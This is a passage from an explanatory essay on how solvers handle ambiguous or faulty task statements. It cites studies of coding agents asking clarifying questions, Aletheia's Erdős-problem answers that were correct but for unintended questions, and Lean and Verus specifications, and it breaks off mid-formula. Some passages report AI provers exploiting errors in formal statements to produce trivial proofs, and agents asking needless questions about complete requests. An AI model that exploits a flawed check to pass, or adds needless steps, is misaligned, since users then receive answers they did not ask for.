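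Asking works best against absurd readings. One answer giving the correct output for [3, 1, 2] rules out the program that returns an empty list, along with every other program that gets that input wrong.

### How many questions it takes

A solver that asks *k* yes-or-no questions can receive at most 2^*k* different sequences of answers. Each sequence can single out only one reading, so *k* questions can separate at most 2^*k* readings. Separating 1,000 readings takes at least ten questions, because nine can separate at most 512. An author who supplies outputs instead of yes-or-no answers can separate more readings with each answer, as in the example, where a single answer separated three programs.

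Reaching this minimum requires questions that divide the readings about equally, and sometimes no input does. Suppose the library contains the ordinary sorting program and 999 faulty versions, each of which fails on exactly one list, different for each version. If the author wants the ordinary program, asking about one input removes at most one faulty version, so the solver needs 999 questions. Jha and Seshia relate this difficulty to the teaching dimension of a class of programs, which is the number of examples that even a well-informed teacher may need to identify one of its members. They prove that a closely related method, in which the oracle replies to each wrong program with a counterexample, needs at least that many examples.

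Knowing what authors usually mean can reduce the average number of questions a solver asks. If one of 1,000 readings has a probability of 90%, the solver can first ask whether that reading is the intended one. Nine times out of ten it can stop there, and otherwise it needs up to ten more questions, so it asks at most two on average. A solver that treats all the readings as equally likely asks about ten.

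### Tests as questions

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, applied the idea to code written by language models. A programmer describes a function in ordinary language. Their system, TiCoder, has a language model write many candidate programs and many tests, then runs every test on every candidate. It shows the programmer the test that divides the candidates most evenly. If *p* candidates pass a test and *f* fail it, the score of the test is

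min(*p*, *f*) / max(*p*, *f*).

With 100 candidates, a test that 50 pass scores 1, and a test that 90 pass scores about 0.11. The programmer replies that the test is right, wrong or undefined, and TiCoder removes the candidates that conflict with the reply. In one variant, the programmer can also supply the correct output.

One task from a standard collection asks for a function that recognises lowercase sequences joined with an underscore. TiCoder might ask whether "aa_bb_cc" should match. The task's hidden tests allow only two sequences in a string, so the answer is no. That answer rules out candidate programs that looked plausible and would have passed simple tests.

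Fakhoury and colleagues tested the system with four language models and two sets of Python tasks, using each task's reference solution in place of a person. Within five questions, the suggested code passed the hidden tests more often, by about 46 percentage points on average. They also ran a study with 15 programmers. Lahiri reports that the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%, and the participants reported less mental effort. An earlier paper on the system, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), found that TiCoder needed an average of 1.7 questions on one set of tasks and 1.5 on the other to propose a test that matched the intent.

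These are large gains for little effort, but the tasks only involved single functions. Lahiri notes that sampling many candidates takes a lot of computation for large blocks of code, and he lists choosing what to clarify as an open problem.

### Whether coding agents notice that something is missing

TiCoder is designed to ask questions, whereas a coding agent, a language model that edits and runs software over many steps, has to decide for itself whether to ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took 500 real reports of software problems that human reviewers had judged complete and used GPT-4o to write shortened versions with details missing. In one experiment, agents received either the full or the shortened report and could question a simulated user. The neutral instructions allowed questions if anything was unclear, and the strongest described asking as critical to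 success. The researchers recorded whether the agent asked anything in its first three turns.

| Model | Asked nothing, shortened report (neutral / strong) | Asked anyway, full report (neutral / strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 18% | 8% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 10% | 0% / 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 6% | 46% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

Stronger encouragement made Llama ask about almost everything, whether or not anything was missing, and had no effect on Qwen. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents, but they show that willingness to ask differs from the ability to notice that something is missing.

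When the researchers required the models to ask questions, every model solved more of the shortened tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full reports, and Llama reached 54% of its own. Qwen asked about six questions per task and Claude Sonnet 4 about four, yet they obtained similar amounts of information. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there.

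In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a client's answers help a coding agent on larger projects. They built 100 tasks from freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. Each task began with an incomplete request. The agent could ask a simulated client unlimited questions, but then had to write the software without further help. For two of the nine models, they compared three conditions.

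| Model | No questions | Questions to the client | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The percentages are the shares of tasks on which the software passed every test. Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between the results without questions and the results with full requirements for the first model, and 52% for the second. The failures under full requirements come from the difficulty of the programming. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models in the ordinary condition with questions, at 67%.

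The instructions told the agents to clarify critical details such as the program's inputs and outputs, so these numbers measure how much asking helps, not whether an agent would ask unprompted. The very low scores without questions also depend on that design, because a program can fail just by expecting its input in the wrong format, and the agent had no way to infer the right one.

### Refusing unless two formalisations agree

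Dai and colleagues tested a form of refusal. Their system translates a task from ordinary language into a formal specification and accepts the result only if two separate translations are equivalent. A language model tends to repeat its mistakes when it translates twice into the same formal language, so Dai and colleagues create two small formal languages for each task.

They first have the model write several specifications, cut these into fragments and turn the fragments into the vocabulary of the two languages. Both languages can express every original specification, but a solver chooses the cuts so that the two versions of a specification differ in structure and renaming symbols can't turn one into the other. The model then translates the task into each language separately, and a solver checks whether any two results mean the same thing.

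The experiments used two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench, with three model configurations. The main rival method, plurality voting, accepts the meaning that occurs most often among the model's translations. The table shows how often each method accepted a specification and how often the accepted specifications were correct. A specification counted as correct if it allowed all the correct outputs tested and caught every faulty program. The ranges span the three configurations.

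| Tasks | Method | Tasks with an accepted specification | Accepted specifications that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Plurality voting | 73% | 21–43% |
| HumanEval+ | Two languages | 30% | 38–65% |
| LiveCodeBench | Plurality voting | 49% | 10–29% |
| LiveCodeBench | Two languages | 9% | 38–59% |

Refusing more often made the accepted specifications more reliable, but at least a third were still wrong by this test. This is partly because both languages come from the same initial specifications, so the model can carry an error into both. When both translations in a pair were wrong, they shared the same wrong meaning 22% of the time on HumanEval+ and 6% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 25% and 10% for pairs in a single language. The low acceptance rates are less severe considering that the model's initial attempts included a correct specification for only 39% of the HumanEval+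 tasks and 13% of the LiveCodeBench tasks.

The method also revealed an ambiguity that voting had hidden. One task asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but doesn't mention the case where the second word is empty. Of 22 valid direct translations, 13 required the answer "true" in that case, and only two belonged to a competing group that required "false". In one of the new languages, eight of ten translations required "false", while in the other all ten required "true". Dai and colleagues conclude that such disagreement can identify a decision for the user to make. Any agreement rule can miss an ambiguity if the model is much more likely to produce one reading, and changing the language is one way to reveal the other.

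### What the solver has to know about the author

Comparing two readings of a specification requires no knowledge of its author. For example, a logic solver can prove that sorting with repeats kept and sorting with repeats removed give different results on [2, 1, 2]. TiCoder's score doesn't depend on knowing the author either, since it only counts passes and failures.

A few questions are enough to choose between readings almost entirely because the list of readings is short, and that list has to be produced first. Suppose the inputs are the 1,000 lists of three digits, the outputs are lists of up to three digits, and the specification asks only for ascending order. Each input has 286 possible outputs, so 286^1,000 different programs meet the specification. Separating them takes at least 8,160 yes-or-no questions, while separating the four programs in the earlier table takes at most three.

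The 2010 method gets its list from a library, and designers can keep as much information about people out of that library as they like. But a library small enough to search may leave out the intended program, and adding components brings in more programs that nobody would want. TiCoder and the two-language method get their readings from language models, which learned from human writing what people tend to mean. The counts that TiCoder uses also reflect some of this knowledge. If 90 of 100 candidates follow one reading, the score weights that reading roughly as if its probability were 90%. The experiments therefore show that asking and refusing can work, but not that they work for a human-blind AI. Designers could instead write the readings themselves, in a dictionary that lists two senses for "remove duplicates", and give the solver no way to add others.

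A solver also has to choose questions that are worth the author's time. A test can divide the candidates evenly on a point the author doesn't care about, such as the order of entries with equal keys. *Asking What Matters* (2026) estimates from 700 incomplete software tasks how strongly each kind of missing information is associated with success, and separately considers whether users can answer the questions. A solver can learn about tasks and users in general from such estimates, but not about a particular user.

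A question can also be too technical. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that DeepSeek-v2 often asked about details of the code that its users were unlikely to know, while the Claude models asked about the behaviour that users wanted to see. Asking about a distinguishing input avoids much of this problem, because anyone who wants a list sorted can say what should happen to [2, 1, 2]. A solver that always picked the shortest distinguishing input would avoid asking the author about a list of 400 numbers, and it could follow this rule without knowing why people prefer short lists.

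Shah's argument that the missing information must come from somewhere still holds when the solver's rule is to ask. Much of the information then comes from the specification's author during the task, and the solver can add it to the specification as examples without keeping it for the next task.

### Wrong answers and needless questions

Jha and Seshia assume that the oracle always answers correctly, but people who write specifications sometimes answer wrongly. If the person who wrote the sorting task carelessly says that [2, 1, 2] should give [1, 2], the solver rules out the program she wants and returns the one that drops repeats. The wrong answer is now an example in the specification, so later checks will enforce it.

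Even rare errors matter when there are many questions. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in ten answers is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer reduces this to about 7%, but only if the errors are independent, and it takes 30 questions. An author who has misunderstood a question will probably give the same wrong answer all three times.

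Some wrong answers come from forcing a choice. An author who never expected repeated numbers has no view on [2, 1, 2], so she has to invent one if she can only answer yes or no. TiCoder allows a third reply, "undefined", which lets her say that the input lies outside the task.

The solver can also misuse a correct answer. Li and colleagues had a second program check the simulated client's replies for accuracy and completeness before the coding agent saw them. When the client fully disclosed requirements missing from the initial request, the agents still explained 2.8% to 6.4% of them incorrectly, depending on the model. Real clients, whose replies nobody checks, would presumably cause more errors. Vijayvargiya and colleagues likewise warn that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real users.

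Authors are also likely to cooperate less if the solver asks too much. Llama asked questions about 93% of complete requests, which gives an author good reason to stop reading them. *ClarEval* (2026), which tests eleven coding agents on tasks with missing goals, missing premises or ambiguous terms, therefore penalises redundant questions. This penalty is a scoring choice, and none of these studies measured how real authors' answers get worse as questions accumulate. The lower mental effort in the TiCoder study suggests that a few concrete questions can save work, at least compared with inspecting code unaided.

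A solver could ask a question only when it expects the answer to save the author more time than it takes. If answering takes her one minute and a wrong program would lose her 100 minutes, a question that would prevent the error is worth asking when the chance of error is above 1%. But that chance depends on how often authors mean each reading, which a human-blind solver may not know. A fixed limit on the number of questions avoids the estimate. With five yes-or-no questions, for example, the solver can separate at most 32 readings, and if several remain after the fifth answer, it has to hedge or refuse.

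## How often solvers answer a question the author did not mean

Default rules, refusals and clarifying questions take effort to set up, which is wasted if gaps in a task statement rarely mislead anyone. Defenders of literal solving expect such gaps to be rare in well-chosen technical tasks, or at least easy to notice once a solver has returned a bad answer. The best evidence on both points comes from mathematics, because people can check whether a proof is correct separately from whether it proves what the author wanted.

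### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

Paul Erdős left over a thousand problems scattered through his papers, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom worked out the most sensible version of a problem where Erdős was ambiguous or unclear. In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematical research agent built on the company's Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 problems then listed as open on the website. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

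Aletheia wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical prose and used a built-in checking step to discard the ones that looked wrong, which left 212. Human mathematicians graded 200 of these and marked the other 12 as ambiguous, in some cases because the question was open-ended.

| Grade | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős did not mean | 50 | 25% |
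| Correct, and for the question he meant | 13 | 6.5% |

Of Aletheia's 63 mathematically correct answers, 50 (about four in five) answered the wrong question. Feng and colleagues call these 50 technically valid but mathematically meaningless. Many, but not all, were trivial. Of the 13 answers to the intended questions, eight were already in the literature.

### Why fifty correct answers missed the point

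Feng and colleagues give no count for each cause, but they say that most of the unintended readings came from conventions. Bloom's website explains how it uses certain technical terms, but nobody had given Aletheia these explanations, and it often chose another legitimate meaning.

"Convolution" can refer to different ways of combining two functions *f* and *g* of whole numbers. The additive convolution at *n* adds up *f*(*a*) × *g*(*b*) over all ordered pairs of positive whole numbers with *a* + *b* = *n*, while the Dirichlet convolution uses the pairs with *a* × *b* = *n*. If both functions always equal 1, the additive convolution at 6 is 5 and the Dirichlet convolution is 4. The same problem statement can be deep under one definition and easy under the other.

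A table of conventions would prevent this kind of failure. It would state which convolution the website means, and a solver could apply the table to every problem without considering what Erdős meant. Bloom had already written the explanations down, so making the table would have taken almost no work.

Other answers failed because the website or Erdős himself had miscopied a condition or left one out. The table does not help with these errors, because the words have their usual meanings and the problem as stated is still not the intended one. Feng and colleagues describe some of these errors as very subtle and document one at length.

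### Problem 75

Problem 75 is about infinite graphs, which consist of points and lines joining some of the points. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to give every two joined points different colours. An independent set is a set of points, no two of which are joined. As stated on the website, the problem was to determine whether some graph has chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, even though its finite pieces contain very large independent sets. Specifically, for every *ε* > 0, every large enough finite piece with *n* points had to contain an independent set of more than *n*^(1−*ε*) points.

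Aletheia answered yes, using a 2020 theorem by Chris Lambie-Hanson that provides graphs with chromatic number ℵ₁ whose finite pieces need very few colours for their size. In Aletheia's graph, a piece with *n* points needs at most log₂ log₂ *n* + 3 colours, so a piece with a million points needs no more than seven. Points of the same colour are never joined, so the most common colour in that piece gives an independent set of at least 142,858 points. The number of colours rises so slowly that the independent set eventually exceeds *n*^(1−*ε*) for any fixed *ε* > 0.

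The proof is correct and the problem it solves isn't trivial, so nothing about the answer looked suspicious. Feng and colleagues learned that the website's version was not the intended one only when they consulted outside experts. Judging by the correction they print for a stronger form of the problem, the missing condition was that the graph should have ℵ₁ points as well as chromatic number ℵ₁. Another of DeepMind's models had answered the stronger form with a graph that has 2^ℵ₁ points, which is more than ℵ₁, so its graph answers the problem as stated but not as corrected.

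The website accurately copied a mistake Erdős made in a 1995 paper, so comparing the two would have revealed nothing wrong. But Erdős had included the missing condition in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi, and again in a different 1995 paper. A solver that compared all three papers could have noticed that they disagreed, but it would still have had to decide which one was mistaken. A majority vote would have worked in this case, but that is clear only in hindsight, and it was experts who found the discrepancy.

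### What the Aletheia figures measure

The rate of four out of five is a share of Aletheia's correct answers. The 50 unintended answers are about 7% of the 700 problems it attempted. The two figures differ so much because a faulty statement is often easier to settle than the intended problem, and Aletheia could settle few of the intended problems. It answered 13 of the 700 (1.9%) as intended. That agrees with an estimate by the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, that AI tools of the time could solve one or two per cent of the open Erdős problems with minimal human help.

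Suppose that 70 of the 700 statements had an easy unintended reading and the other 630 did not. If a solver answers 50 of the 70 in the unintended way and solves 13 of the 630, 21% of its correct answers address the intended question. If a stronger solver makes the same 50 mistakes but solves 300 of the 630, the figure is 86%, even though the statements are equally faulty. The share of correct answers that are unintended should therefore be highest on tasks at the edge of what a solver can do. This weakens the case for literal solving, since powerful new solvers are needed for tasks that existing ones find hard.

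Aletheia is far from human-blind. Its underlying model, Gemini, learned from human writing, which presumably included plenty of mathematics from Erdős's field and showed how people in it use their terms. This did not prevent the 50 misreadings. A correctness check will accept a correct proof of an easy misreading. The evidence does not refute premise 4 of the dilemma, because charitable solving may still require an author model. But it does count against the hope that a solver with information about people will use it to fill gaps without further encouragement.

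All these grades rest on judgements about what Erdős meant, and he died in 1996. Feng and colleagues refer to what he "likely intended". Such judgements would be more reliable if graders could ask the author, who would probably have settled the question about Problem 75 quickly.

### What a formal statement changes

Aletheia worked from statements in ordinary language. Whoever writes a statement in Lean must choose between two kinds of convolution, so the solver cannot. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which presents a system for translating mathematical papers into Lean, describes the 6.5% figure as a gap that a complete Lean proof closes. Feng and colleagues, however, say that formal verification cannot help with misread or faulty problems.

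The numbers mostly support Feng and colleagues. A perfect proof checker would have rejected the 137 flawed answers and left 63, of which 13 were on target, raising the on-target share from 6.5% to 21%. Raising it to 100% would also require someone to supply the right statement. The system in *LeanMarathon* receives its target statements in a separate file, so its users have already done this.

A formally verified proof can still answer a question the author may not have meant, as with Erdős Problem 124. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on a Lean version of the problem from *Formal Conjectures*, and it returned a proof within hours. Bloom soon qualified the news in an online thread, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025). Erdős had asked two versions of the problem, a harder one in a 1996 paper with three co-authors and an easier one in two of his own problem collections, dated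 1997. Aristotle had solved the easier one, and its proof did not appear to apply to the harder one. Bloom thought Erdős might simply have miswritten the problem in the collections, but called this pure speculation.

Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao as saying that Erdős left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result, Brown's criterion. The reports that Aristotle proved a weaker version are therefore well founded. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement also contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't rely on it.

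A third Erdős problem that Aristotle worked on, Problem 480, had a simpler fault. The mathematical physicist John Baez reports that Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formalisation.

### Problem 728 and the repair of a vague question

Problem 728 had a better outcome. It asks how large *k* = *a* + *b* − *n* can be if *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × *k*!. Without further conditions, *k* can be arbitrarily large, because setting *b* = *n* gives *k* = *a* and makes both products equal to *a*! × *n*! for every *a*. A condition such as *a*, *b* ≤ (1 − *ε*)*n* rules out this solution, but the website's wording was vague.

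Participants in the website's forum considered Kevin Barreto's first proof only a partial result. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Aristotle formally proved the version they took to be the real one on 6 January 2026, two days after Barreto's first announcement. It showed that for any constants 0 < *C*₁ < *C*₂ there are infinitely many examples in which *k* lies between *C*₁ log *n* and *C*₂ log *n*, with *a* and *b* both between *εn* and (1 − *ε*)*n*. The Decoder reports that Tao judged this result, unlike earlier claims, to be true to the original question.

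Defenders of literal solving can cite this case as a success for the repair loop. People saw that the question was vague, wrote a better one and ran the solver again. Rewriting the question required understanding what Erdős meant, but GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle could work from the improved version alone. The loop was quick because interested experts happened to be watching.

Sometimes such a group cannot settle on one reading. Problem 741 uses the word "density", which means the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. If the share among the first *N* numbers approaches a limit as *N* grows, that limit is the density. If it keeps swinging, the upper and lower densities are roughly the highest and lowest values it keeps returning to. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that AlphaProof Nexus, another DeepMind system, disproved part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density,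 while the version for lower density remains open. A solver that hedges between these readings therefore cannot give one answer that fits all three.

### How often formal statements mislead provers

AlphaProof Nexus attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems from *Formal Conjectures* and resolved nine. The nine belong to seven problems, of which *FrontierMath Erdős* counts four as unambiguously resolved. The other three are Problem 741, a second problem with one of its three parts still open, and a third for which the system settled only a variant, which Erdős had also posed. This is a much better record than Aletheia's. None of the nine results appears to be meaningless, and those that fall short do so because they are incomplete.

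The same system did better still on conjectures about integer sequences. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark built from such conjectures, reports that a human reviewed all 44 that AlphaProof Nexus had resolved and found no faulty formalisation. If the 44 were a random sample of the system's successes, the true fault rate could still be as high as 6.6%, because at that rate 44 clean results would occur one time in 20. *OEIS Open* also says that some of the conjectures in its collection are likely misstated. The rate may be low because an encyclopedia entry for a sequence lists its first terms, so anyone can test a formal definition against them, whereas a definition involving an infinite graph can't be tested this way.

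Raw collections such as *Formal Conjectures* do worse. People have corrected 291 faulty statements in it, about 4% of the collection, and nobody knows how many remain. The maintainers regularly run automatic provers over the whole collection, and they say that inspecting the results mainly turns up misstated problems. As in the Aletheia study, a small share of faulty statements makes up a large share of the successes.

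In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) built a program at Meta that keeps a language model working on a Lean proof until a checker accepts it. They tried it on 236 statements that the collection marked as open, and it settled eight of them. It also exposed several faulty statements by finding short disproofs, including one for a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a hypothesis. The maintainers have since repaired most of the faults, so a literal solver is useful for finding errors in a collection that people keep correcting.

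Repairing a formal statement can also improve the informal one. Problem 978 originally asked whether a polynomial *f* takes infinitely many values that are (*k* − 2)-power-free, meaning that no prime raised to the power *k* − 2 divides them. Suppose *k* = 5 and every value of *f* is divisible by 8. Then no value is cube-free, and the answer is no for a reason unrelated to the problem's difficulty. After several attempts to state the question in Lean, mathematicians added conditions that exclude such cases, and the informal problem now includes those conditions.

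### How FrontierMath Erdős guards its statements

Epoch AI, a research organisation, and Bloom took more precautions when they built *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose the problems from 652 open ones. The benchmark contains 68 formal conjectures, 50 of them from *Formal Conjectures*. Where that collection had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that best represented it. An automatic pipeline translated the other 18 into Lean, and he reviewed each translation against the original.

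Some problems needed rewriting, such as the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7. A solver in this benchmark can only prove or disprove a statement, so Epoch and Bloom replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each number.

A separate program called Comparator then accepts a proof only if the theorem and every definition it depends on are identical to a trusted copy. This stops a solver from proving a theorem that only resembles the conjecture, or from redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes obvious. Comparator does not check whether the trusted copy states the question Erdős asked, so the benchmark depends on Bloom for that.

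GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures within the standard budget of $300 each, and four other models resolved none. Astra resolved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings. *FrontierMath Erdős* presents all five as answers to the problems Erdős posed, and Bloom has written informal explanations of them. Five results are too few to estimate how often solvers answer an unintended question, but they are consistent with the view that a careful expert can close most gaps in the problem statements before the solver starts. Doing so for these 68 statements took the time of someone who knows the whole field.

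### Specifications for programs

Language models increasingly write the specifications for programs. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this, using 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website. AI agents had to turn each problem description into a formal specification for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. Each specification has two parts, one defining which inputs are valid and the other which outputs are correct.

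In their example, a program must return the leftmost position of a given number in a sorted list, counting from 0. Suppose the specification requires only that the number be at the returned position. For the list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and the number 20, it then accepts position 3 as well as the correct answer, position 1.

To find such gaps, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether each specification accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of the examples for rejection came from "hacks", inputs that competitors design to break a rival's program after it has passed all the official tests. Human programmers had therefore already written many programs that passed the tests but were wrong.

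| Model | Accepted everything it should | Also rejected everything it should | Lost by the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% | 6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% | 24% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% | 12% |

The middle columns give shares of the 581 tasks. The last column gives the share of specifications counted in the first middle column that were too permissive. For GPT-5.3-Codex, one in four specifications that looked right on good examples also accepted something they should have rejected. This share ranges from 6% to 25% depending on the model, and newer models may do better.

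These percentages measure gaps only roughly. A specification that allows invalid inputs makes a program handle more cases than necessary, but doesn't let a wrong program pass. A specification that leaves out valid inputs does create a gap, because a certified program may do anything on those inputs. For example, if the search specification requires every number in the list to be larger than the one before, a program may crash on [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and still pass. Agarwal and colleagues count this error in the specification as a failure to accept something valid, so it lowers the first column of percentages and doesn't appear in the last.

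The mistakes seldom came from misunderstanding the task. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and each input had a single correct output. When asked for an ordinary Python program instead, the same model solved 153 of them, or 82%. This complicates Drexler's proposal to have a well-informed outer system write specifications for an ignorant solver, because a system can know what the user wants and still specify it incorrectly.

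Solvers can answer an unintended question more often when a program only has to pass tests or a similar check. This happened with one in three of the patches that passed CodeMechanic's check.

### How many of the failures were easy to see

Literal solving can still be useful when many answers are unintended, if people recognise those answers at once. In the Aletheia study, mathematicians, most of whom did not specialise in the problems, first went through the answers quickly and passed 27 candidates on to domain experts. If those 27 included the final 13, at most 14 of the 50 unintended answers reached the experts, and the quick pass stopped at least 36 of them, or 72%. This estimate is shaky because Feng and colleagues warn that the quick judgements may have been noisy, and a diagram in their paper shows the experts making the whole reduction from 63 to 13. They also say that the longest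 and hardest part of the project was the final check of whether the answers were already known and whether they addressed the intended problems.

Some faults are simple enough for a program to find. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a collection of algebra problems in Lean, screens its statements for eleven suspicious patterns. One is a theorem whose conclusion is "true". Another is a conclusion of the form "*P* or not *P*", which holds in classical logic whatever *P* is. Lean accepts such theorems, and recognising them takes no knowledge of the author.

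According to *Formal Conjectures*, errors in the source are the hardest kind for a Lean expert without specialist knowledge to fix. Mistranslations are the easiest, because the expert can compare them with a clear original, and they made up more than four fifths of the corrected statements. This ratio is better than the Aletheia study suggests, but it counts only errors that somebody noticed, and subtle ones are more likely to be missed.

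An unexpectedly easy answer is often the best warning that a problem was misstated. Feng and colleagues think the flaw in Problem 124 was more obvious than the one in Problem 75 because the solution to Problem 124 followed trivially from known results. A designer could add a rule that flags any short proof of a supposedly hard conjecture, but it would produce false alarms because some open problems really are easy. For example, an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, and the paper's authors seem not to have known that Erdős had posed it. The rule would probably have flagged Problem 75 too, since the proof takes about a page once Lambie-Hanson's theorem is granted, but the flag alone would not have shown which condition was missing.

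For programs, asking a language model to read the specification catches most errors but misses many. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge 191 of its own specifications that compiled but were wrong, it approved 49 of them, or 26%. Running the specifications on concrete examples exposed all 49, but only because competitors had spent years collecting inputs that break plausible programs. Few people writing a new specification have a comparable set of tests.

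## Whether a default rule is a hidden model of the author

A default rule works without test cases, but somebody has to choose it. On the sorting task, the least-change rule gave the right list only when it counted swaps, and a designer would be unlikely to choose that measure without knowing that people who ask for a sorted list want their own numbers back. Critics therefore regard a good default as a hidden author model, because the solver benefits from what the designer has learned about what authors usually want. Defenders reply that the solver gets only the finished rule, not the observations behind it, so it can't use those observations to work out anything else about people.

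### Three questions about a rule

This dispute mixes three separate questions: where the rule's information came from, whether the rule adapts to the individual author, and whether the solver can use it to predict anyone's reactions.

The answers can differ for a single rule. Suppose the designers of an engineering solver notice that engineers forget the wear caused by repeated heating, so they make the solver test every part for it. The information behind the rule came from watching people, but the rule doesn't adapt to them, because every engineer gets the same test. Whether the rule helps the solver predict reactions depends on what other information the solver has. With information only about materials, it can't determine whether the test exists because engineers forget the wear or because a regulator demands the test. With thousands of accident reports as well, it might guess the reason,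 and then guess where inspectors don't look.

Turning knowledge into a rule also loses some of it. The rule "prefer a sorted list to an empty one" follows from the earlier illustrative figures of 0.2 and 0.001 for how often each kind of author writes only "in order". It would also follow from 0.2 and 0.19 if the two wishes are equally common, so a solver that has only the rule can't recover the figures.

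The critics are right if "author model" is understood broadly, since every default that beats guessing contains a little of one. But Kumar and Garrabrant's worries about audits and manipulation concern the third question, and a rule based on close study of people may not help a solver predict how anyone will react.

### Turning a listener into a ranking

Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, tested how much of a solver's reasoning about its user a fixed rule can preserve. In their main experiments, the programs are regular expressions, patterns that match some strings and not others. If a user gives 123-7890 as an example of what to match, a literal solver may return the pattern that matches every string. The pragmatic listener in the speech act equations avoids this, because a user who wanted to match everything would probably not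 have chosen that example.

The listener's calculation is slow. The work grows with the square of the number of programs, multiplied by the number of possible examples. Pu and colleagues therefore do the reasoning in advance:

1. For each program in a library, a simulated speaker picks the most informative example, then the next most informative, up to a set number.
2. After each example, the pragmatic listener ranks the programs that still fit, and the system stores this ranking.
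3. A second procedure puts all the programs in random order. It repeatedly draws two programs from a stored ranking and swaps them in the overall order if the two orders disagree.
4. It stops when the rate of swapping levels off.

In another version, small neural networks learn to give each program a score that agrees with the stored rankings as often as possible. Both versions produce a single ranking of the whole library. When a real user gives examples, the system discards the programs that don't fit and returns the highest-ranked program that remains, without any further reasoning about the user.

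### Four strings and four programs

Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2023), in an earlier version of *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, work through a library of four patterns and four possible examples. The table shows the probability that the pragmatic listener assigns to each pattern after one example. A dash means the pattern doesn't match the example.

| Example | A single 0 | One or more 0s, then one 1 | Two 0s, then one or more 1s | One or more 0s, then any number of 1s or none |
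|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | – | – | 0.18 |
| 01 | – | 0.74 | – | 0.26 |
| 001 | – | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| 00 | – | – | – | 1 |
| Weight | 2 | 1.2 | 3 | 0.43 |

Only the second and fourth patterns match the string 01, so a literal listener gives each a probability of 1/2. A user who wants the second pattern could give 01 or 001, from which the literal listener would choose that pattern with probabilities 1/2 and 1/3. The simulated speaker chooses between the strings in proportion to these probabilities, so it gives 01 with probability 0.6. A user who wants the fourth pattern can choose among all four strings and gives 01 with probability only 0.21. The pragmatic listener divides 0.6 and 0.21 by their sum to get the 0.74 and 0.26 in the table.

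The last row contains the fixed ranking. If *n*(*u*) is the number of patterns that match string *u*, the weight of pattern *w* is

*c*(*w*) = 1 / (the sum of 1/*n*(*u*) over all strings *u* that *w* matches).

The third pattern matches only 001, which three patterns match, so its weight is 1/(1/3) = 3. The fourth pattern matches everything, so its weight is 1/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1), or about 0.43. From highest weight to lowest, the order is therefore the third pattern, the first, the second and the fourth.

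With this ranking, each pattern has a string that retrieves it: 0 for the first, 01 for the second, 001 for the third and 00 for the fourth. The 2023 version's illustration instead ranks the second pattern above the third. That order doesn't match that version's tables, and no single string would then retrieve the third pattern.

### Why one example is enough for a perfect ranking

Pu and colleagues prove that such a ranking always exists when the user gives one example and each example either fits a program or doesn't. The literal listener divides each row of the table by the number of programs in it, which multiplies the whole row by one number. The speaker rescales each column, and the pragmatic listener rescales each row again. For every program that fits the example, the final probability therefore has the form

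*L*₁(*w* | *u*) = *r*(*u*) × *c*(*w*),

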